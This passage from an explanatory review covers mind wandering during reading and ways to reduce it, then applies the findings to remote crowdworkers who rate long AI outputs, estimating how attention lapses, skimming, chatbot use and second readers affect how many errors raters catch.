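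Students in this experiment couldn't go back in the story, so noticing a lapse could not help them recover what they had missed. Ordinary readers can go back, and D'Mello and Mills cite a 2017 study suggesting that readers have about a 50% chance of rereading a line or two after a lapse. Rereading that little would repair only a very short lapse, so telling readers to return to the last passage they remember might be more useful than paying them to notice lapses.

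### Mindfulness training

Mindfulness exercises teach people to notice when their attention has drifted from the present and to bring it back without judging themselves. This might shorten lapses even if they begin just as often.

*The Mind That Wanders*, by Pachai, Acai and colleagues, describes a 2013 experiment in which Mrazek and colleagues tested a two-week course. Participants attended four 45-minute classes a week and meditated for ten minutes a day, for a total of more than eight hours. Afterwards, their minds wandered less during a reading test from a graduate entrance exam, and their scores improved. Zanesco and colleagues found that experienced meditators also reported fewer lapses after long retreats.

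The evidence that long training helps readers is fairly good. People who have just finished a course on attention may be reluctant to admit that their minds still wander, but that cannot explain their better reading scores or why the meditators noticed gibberish sooner after their retreats. However, people who sign up for a retreat may be unusually willing to practise.

Short exercises are less promising. D'Mello and Mills report that training of less than half an hour has been less effective. In a 2018 experiment by Clinton and colleagues, readers did better on a comprehension test after a brief breathing exercise, but their minds wandered as much as before. If the exercise improved comprehension, it probably did so in another way, perhaps by calming readers.

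### Breaks and a choice of text

Pachai and colleagues consider regular breaks one of the most potent ways to reduce mind wandering, because a pause may restore a person's capacity for attention. The lecture experiments suggest that what people do during a break matters. All of Szpunar's students stopped equally often, but those who did only arithmetic during the breaks still reported mind wandering at 41% of probes. Because arithmetic is not very restful and every group took breaks, the experiment can't show whether a walk or a cup of coffee would help someone halfway through a long report.

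Letting people choose texts that interest them should help them stay attentive, but Fulmer and colleagues found that low interest went with more lapses mainly when the text was easy. D'Mello and Mills mention a 2014 simulation by Kopp and colleagues, which suggested that matching texts and test stakes to each reader's interest, memory and fluency could reduce lapses. A team of checkers could try a simple version by dividing up documents according to preference, but they would still have to assign the unpopular ones.

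### Weighing the evidence and the costs

The questions in the experiment by Welhaf and colleagues took ten minutes in total, about a fifth of the length of the lecture. A seven-point reduction in mind wandering over 52 minutes amounts to less than four extra minutes of attention. If questions help readers no more than that, a checker might do better to spend the ten minutes rereading the most important pages.

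Interruptions can also make a text harder to follow. Foroughi, Werner and colleagues (2015) review earlier experiments in which interruptions did not impair people's memory for facts from a passage. In their own experiments, interruptions did impair comprehension when people had to connect information across the text, as someone checking it for contradictions must do. Questions should therefore do less harm at the end of a section than in the middle of an argument.

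Factual questions can also encourage shallow reading. Some students who got gaze-triggered questions began to skim for keywords that might come up. Questions that ask for an explanation are harder to prepare for by skimming, but whoever writes them and judges the answers has to know the document well.

The table ranks the measures by how well the evidence supports them for reading:

| Measure | Effect on lapses during reading | Main cost |
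|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness training over weeks or months | Fewer reported lapses in two studies | Many hours of practice |
| Questions or recall between sections | Fewer lapses in one experiment that combined transcripts and videos | Interruptions, keyword search and longer reading time |
| Choice of text | Fewer lapses in some cases | Unpopular documents still need a reader |
| Breaks | Only indirect evidence, from lectures | Extra time |
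| Pay for catching lapses | More reports, but no better detection of gibberish | Money, and possibly false reports |
| A short breathing exercise | No effect on lapses in one experiment | A few minutes |
| Telling readers that the text matters | No detectable effect in one experiment | Almost none |

Recall between sections is a more practical measure to try than meditation training, because few employers would send checkers on a course before giving them a report. A checker could stop at the end of each section, look away from the document and write two sentences about what the section claimed. This needs no prepared questions, and a checker who can't write the sentences knows to reread that section.

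## Remote workers and people who rate long AI outputs

AI companies train their models partly on human judgements. Typically, a person called a rater or annotator reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and the company uses many such choices to adjust the model. Raters often work from home for a small fee, and some of the answers they judge are now as long as reports. If a rater's mind wanders while they read a false claim, they may pick the answer that contains it.

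Most studies of mindless reading tested students in laboratories. Raters may be less attentive than those students because nobody is watching them, or more attentive because they have to judge what they read.

### Attention outside the laboratory

In one comparison, people were inattentive about as often outside the laboratory as inside it. Mind wandering and distraction were equally common in the laboratory, but distraction was more common than mind wandering outside it, where people also did worse on a memory test. A probe about mind wandering alone could therefore miss much of the inattention of someone working at home.

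Many remote participants also do something else during a study. Drody, Pereira and Smilek (2023), in *A desire for distraction*, combined data from nearly 3,000 people in online studies and found that 38% had used other media while taking part. The rate ranged from 9% to 85% across studies.

The type of task probably explains some of this range. *The importance of time perspective in media multitasking behavior* reports that 46% of participants multitasked during a survey but only 16.5% during a computer task. Audio accounted for about four fifths of the multitasking during the computer task and about a third during the survey. Rating AI answers is more like the survey, because raters can usually stop at any point without missing anything.

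How much workers' minds wander also depends on where they are recruited. Albert and Smilek (2023), in *Comparing attentional disengagement between Prolific and MTurk samples*, gave the same task to people from two online marketplaces for small paid jobs, Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). For about 25 minutes, participants did a memory task involving the positions of shapes and answered occasional thought probes. The odds of mind wandering were 4.4 times as high on MTurk, so a rate of 10% on Prolific would correspond to about 33% on MTurk. The MTurk workers were also much less accurate and more likely to use other media.

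Albert and Smilek then repeated the experiment, paying MTurk workers more ($8.40 instead of $6.25) and requiring them to have completed more than 1,000 jobs. The difference in mind wandering was no longer statistically significant, but MTurk workers were still less accurate and multitasked more. Because pay and selection changed together, the experiment can't show which of them helped. It also tested memory for shapes, so it is only indirect evidence about reading.

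### What an attention check detects

Researchers who can't watch their participants often rely on *attention checks*, questions that anyone who reads them should get right. For example, participants might have to choose "disagree" or solve 17 − 12. These checks detect people who don't read the questions at all, such as those who click at random or give every question the same answer.

A brief lapse is much harder to detect this way. Suppose a reader's mind wanders 30% of the time and they fail every check that falls during a lapse. They would still pass at least two out of three checks 78% of the time. In practice they would do even better, because a check interrupts the reading and requires a response, which can bring their attention back.

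Pass rates fit this explanation. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* used three checks and first excluded only people who failed at least two. This rule removed hardly anyone from Prolific or MTurk, but it removed between a fifth and a quarter of the participants from Qualtrics and from one of two Pollfish samples. If lapses regularly caused failures, and these participants' minds wandered as often as those of laboratory readers, the rule should have removed a noticeable share from every platform.

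Harder checks produce very different results on MTurk. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, tested more than 1,300 workers in 2024 with five checks. Two were sums, and two were obviously true statements, such as that a runner who finishes a marathon in extreme heat is likely to be tired. The fifth stated that a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad, and only the strongest disagreement counted as correct.

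| Checks passed | Ordinary workers | "Master" workers, selected by MTurk |
|---|---|---|
| Both sums | Most | At least 90% |
| Both sums and both obvious statements | About 40% | At least 90% |
| All five | Under 20% | At least 90% |

Some people who had read the last check probably failed it because the scoring was strict, but that can't explain why most ordinary workers had already failed one of the easier statements. Ordinary workers also tended to give similar answers to every question, so the problem seems to be careless answering rather than brief lapses.

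Passing the checks did not guarantee careful answers either. The questionnaire included each item twice in different words, so attentive people should have answered both versions similarly. The average correlation between the two sets of answers was about 0.7 for master workers. In the main experiment, it was at most about 0.2 for ordinary workers and below 0.5 for those who passed all five checks. Workers with an approval rating of at least 95% from earlier jobs were no more reliable than those recruited without that requirement.

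Pew Research Center also found that most bogus respondents in opinion polls passed checks for attention and speed. It classed people as bogus if, for example, they took the survey several times or approved of everything they were asked about. They made up 7% of a poll of crowdsourced workers.

Recruitment methods also affect how often people answer carelessly outside these marketplaces. Gallup compared its own survey panel with samples of people who had signed up to take surveys, using 20 warning signs of poor data. Adults aged 18 to 29 averaged 1.1 warning signs in Gallup's panel and 3.5 in the other samples.

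An employer can use attention checks to find raters who are barely reading, but a rater who passes every check may still have missed several pages of a long answer. A question about a detail near the end would be a better test, although it would cover only that detail.

### What reading time can show

The time a rater spends on an answer can show that they skipped part of it. A 6,000-word answer takes 25 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A rater who finishes in five minutes would have had to read 1,200 words a minute, so they almost certainly did not read it all.

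A plausible completion time is weaker evidence of attention. In Albert and Smilek's first experiment, a study designed to last 45 minutes took people on MTurk an average of 70 minutes and people on Prolific 44. Some of the MTurk workers may have taken breaks or done other things during the extra time. A rater could likewise open a long answer, watch a video for 20 minutes and then choose at random.

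Even honest raters work at very different speeds. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories, and their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers kept the ratings of one very fast participant because that person was a professional reader and worked at a steady pace throughout. These are sensible reasons to doubt that the rater was rushing, but a steady pace across pairs doesn't show whether the rater slowed down for difficult passages within a story, which would be better evidence of attention.

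### Workers who pass the task to an AI

Some remote workers now use AI for tasks meant to collect human judgements. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, and 44% reported seeing signs of AI use in data from crowdsourced workers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes studies in which up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory evidently involved AI; one answer included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

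These figures come from researchers who noticed a problem, so they don't show how common AI use is in general. Xu and Malkin (2026) measured it more systematically in July and August 2025 for *A Penny for Your Prompts*. They recruited 250 people for surveys about drones and privacy, and recorded when participants copied questions or pasted in text. They suspected that 8% of participants in the basic survey on Prolific used AI for at least one written answer, compared with more than 80% on MTurk. They suspected nobody in a Prolific group that was asked not to use AI, but with only 50 people per group, the drop from four suspected users to none could be chance.

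The suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with just over six for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. Researchers who look for unusually fast completion, one of the two most common methods in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, could therefore miss these workers. Suspected AI users also did worse on a multiple-choice question about a paragraph in the questionnaire, with 67% answering correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Current chatbots answered the question correctly, so Xu and Malkin think these workers may have used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading.

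Fully automated respondents seem to be less common than people who get help from a chatbot. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected automation in 11–16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% elsewhere. Differences in quality between human respondents from different kinds of platform were several times larger than the effect of AI. However, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that Prolific paid for the study and that outside researchers can't examine the company's detection tool.

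None of these studies tested people who compare AI answers, and AI use would be harder to detect in that work. A rater could copy both answers into a chatbot, ask which is better, and click on that one without pasting anything back. The rating would then come from the chatbot, so measures to improve the rater's attention would make no difference.

### How raters read AI answers

No published study appears to have interrupted raters of long AI outputs with thought probes, so nobody knows how often their minds wander. Researchers have recorded how raters read, but mostly with short answers.

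The most detailed record comes from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), in which 300 people recruited on Prolific each compared ten pairs of answers. All the text was blurred, and participants uncovered it by moving the mouse along the words, so the researchers could estimate which words people read and for how long. Each question and its two answers averaged 356 words in total, so a whole session involved much less text than one 6,000-word output.

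Participants rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more as it went on, particularly in the answer they rejected. De Langis and colleagues suggest that people often made up their minds before the end. Deciding early saves time if the rest of the answer is of the same quality as the beginning, but a serious error near the end might not affect the rating.

In 54% of comparisons, participants went back to a section they had left. They returned to their chosen answer in 38% of cases and to the rejected one in 25%. They seemed to go back mainly to confirm their choice, though doing so could also help them recover something missed during a lapse in attention.

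The study can't show how much of the skipping resulted from mind wandering. A person whose mind has wandered might still move the mouse steadily over every word, and an attentive person might stop early because one answer is obviously worse. The researchers also discarded pauses of more than four seconds on a word, partly because the person might have been distracted. This is reasonable for estimating reading time, but it removes what may be some of the clearest signs of a lapse in attention.

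Agreement between raters is not a good substitute for a measure of attention, because two raters who both stop reading halfway can agree and miss the same error. Any two participants chose the same answer 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Pairs who agreed had read slightly faster than pairs who disagreed, at about 190 words a minute against 178, perhaps because their comparisons were easier. Both groups had covered almost the same share of the words.

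Eye tracking could show more about how people read AI answers. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they judged AI answers, and found different reading patterns for preferred and rejected answers. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes a system that records gaze and mouse movements while people question a chatbot and rate its replies. Both studies are about what people prefer. To measure lapses, researchers would need to add thought probes or planted errors.

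For longer outputs, the evidence is mainly about how much time raters spend. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), raters took 45–50 minutes to read and compare three AI research reports. At 240 words a minute, they could read about 11,000 to 12,000 words in that time if they never stopped to think or check a source. When the raters also had to judge each report's relevance, completeness and citations, the average time rose to 90 minutes. Even then, they checked the citations for only five to eight central claims per report, so they could easily have missed a false citation elsewhere.

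*CQA-Eval* (2025) reports that experts took about four minutes to judge a medical answer of several paragraphs as a whole, and nearly eight minutes to judge it sentence by sentence. When they judged only three sampled sentences, they took about as long as they did for the whole answer, and agreement between experts did not fall. Sampling may be a good way to compare the average quality of two AI systems, but it can't show that a particular answer is free of errors.

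None of these studies planted errors in outputs of different lengths, so they don't show how many more errors raters miss as an answer gets longer.

### An estimate for one long output

Laboratory results can still give a rough idea of how much a rater's mind might wander. Suppose a rater reads a 6,000-word output once from start to finish in 25 minutes. Two of the growth curves for mind wandering suggest that the rater would be off task for about 13% to 32% of that time. The higher figure is the 25-minute average of the curve for Kahmann and colleagues' students, who read factual texts. The lower figure is the average for Steindorf's readers, who read a detective story.

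The estimate also needs the chance that the rater notices an error. Nobody has measured this for long AI outputs, so the following figures are assumptions. Suppose that raters catch 70% of errors while they are paying attention and 20% during a lapse. The two-part formula for missed errors then gives these detection rates:

- **With 32% of the time off task:** 0.68 × 70% + 0.32 × 20% = 54%
- **With 13% of the time off task:** 0.87 × 70% + 0.13 × 20% = 64%

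Under these assumptions, a rater who never lapsed would catch seven of ten errors on average, and one who lapsed at these rates would catch between five and six and a half. Lapses would account for about a third of the missed errors at the higher rate and a sixth at the lower one. Most of the misses would occur even with perfect attention.

The result depends heavily on how easy the errors are to notice. The other two rows below use different assumptions:

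| Kind of error | Caught while attentive | Caught during a lapse | Detection at 13% off task | Detection at 32% off task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaring | 90% | 10% | 80% | 64% |
| Moderate | 70% | 20% | 64% | 54% |
| Subtle | 30% | 10% | 27% | 24% |

Attention lapses reduce detection most when errors are obvious, because an attentive rater would catch nearly all of them. Even a fully attentive rater would catch only 30% of subtle errors, such as a plausible but wrong figure. For those errors, an employer would gain more by giving raters the sources and time to check them than by improving raters' attention.

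The average rates of mind wandering across readers were higher than the rates on the curves, at 39% for Kahmann's students and 16% for Steindorf's readers when the text was clear. At those rates, 51% and 62% of moderate errors would be detected, respectively.

The rater would also catch fewer errors as they read on. On Kahmann's curve, detection of moderate errors would fall from 57% at the start of the output to 50% at the end. If the rater then read a second output of the same length, they would catch about 46% of the moderate errors in it, compared with 54% in the first. The second output might therefore seem more accurate just because the rater was less attentive. This forecast is rough, because it extends the curve beyond the 30 minutes that Kahmann's students read for. De Langis and colleagues found no preference for either position, but the answers they tested were too short to show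 whether this happens.

### Why raters may do better or worse

Raters have a more active task than people who read a story in a laboratory. They know they must choose between the answers, which may lead them to look for faults. Experts may also recognise false claims at once, which would raise the detection rate even if their minds wandered as much as anyone else's.

Albert and Smilek's second experiment suggests that better pay and stricter selection might reduce lapses. Raters can also reread passages, which the estimate does not account for. Rereading would help most if raters returned to the parts they had missed, but de Langis's participants returned most often to the answer they preferred.

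Other conditions make lapses more likely. Raters seldom choose the subject and may have little interest in it. Two AI answers to the same question may have much of the same content, so reading the second can feel like rereading the first. A paid shift may involve many long outputs, whereas the laboratory readers finished in about half an hour. Those readers also couldn't do much else while they read, but a rater at home may be answering messages or listening to a podcast.

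Deliberate skimming could make raters miss more errors than mind wandering does. Suppose a rater stops four fifths of the way through the 6,000-word output because the better answer already seems obvious. Their detection of moderate errors would fall from 54% to 44% on Kahmann's curve and from 64% to 51% on Steindorf's. On Steindorf's curve, skipping the last fifth would reduce detection about twice as much as all the lapses in attention.

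The 54–64% range is therefore best treated as an example of how the calculation works. The true figure for a particular team could easily be higher or lower. An employer could replace the assumptions with measurements by planting known errors in some outputs and giving raters a few thought probes.

### When a second reader helps

A second reader can make up for the first reader's lapses only if the two lapse in different places. Suppose each reader's mind wanders 32% of the time. If their lapses are unrelated, both will be off task at about 10% of the errors in the text (0.32 × 0.32). If they always lapse at the same points, both will be off task at 32% of the errors.

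A second reader can also catch errors that the first missed while attentive, but only if the two tend to miss different ones. These are the chances that at least one of two readers catches a moderate error, compared with 54% for one reader alone:

| | Lapses unrelated | Lapses always in the same places |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive readers miss different errors by chance | 79% | 73% |
| Attentive readers always miss the same errors | 66% | 58% |

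In the worst case, a second reader adds only four percentage points for twice the cost. Real teams probably fall between these extremes, because the text causes some lapses. Both readers are likely to drift off during a difficult or boring passage, and if both start on page 1, they will reach the last pages after the same amount of reading. The tendency to skip the ends of answers would also leave the same passages unread.

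How an employer combines the ratings also affects how many errors it catches. If three readers each have a 54% chance of catching an error and their misses are unrelated, at least one will catch it 90% of the time. But a majority will catch it only 56% of the time, hardly better than one reader. Researchers who collect preferences often reduce several ratings to a single label by majority vote or averaging. This is sensible for matters of taste, but it can hide a false claim that only one rater noticed. Raters should therefore be able to report an error separately from their preference, so that someone can check it even if the others missed it.

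An employer could also have the second reader start halfway through and read the first half last, so that the two readers are less likely to lose focus on the same pages. This would work best with reports whose sections make sense on their own. Nobody seems to have tested it with raters, but it would at least prevent both readers from reaching the same final pages at the end of a long session.
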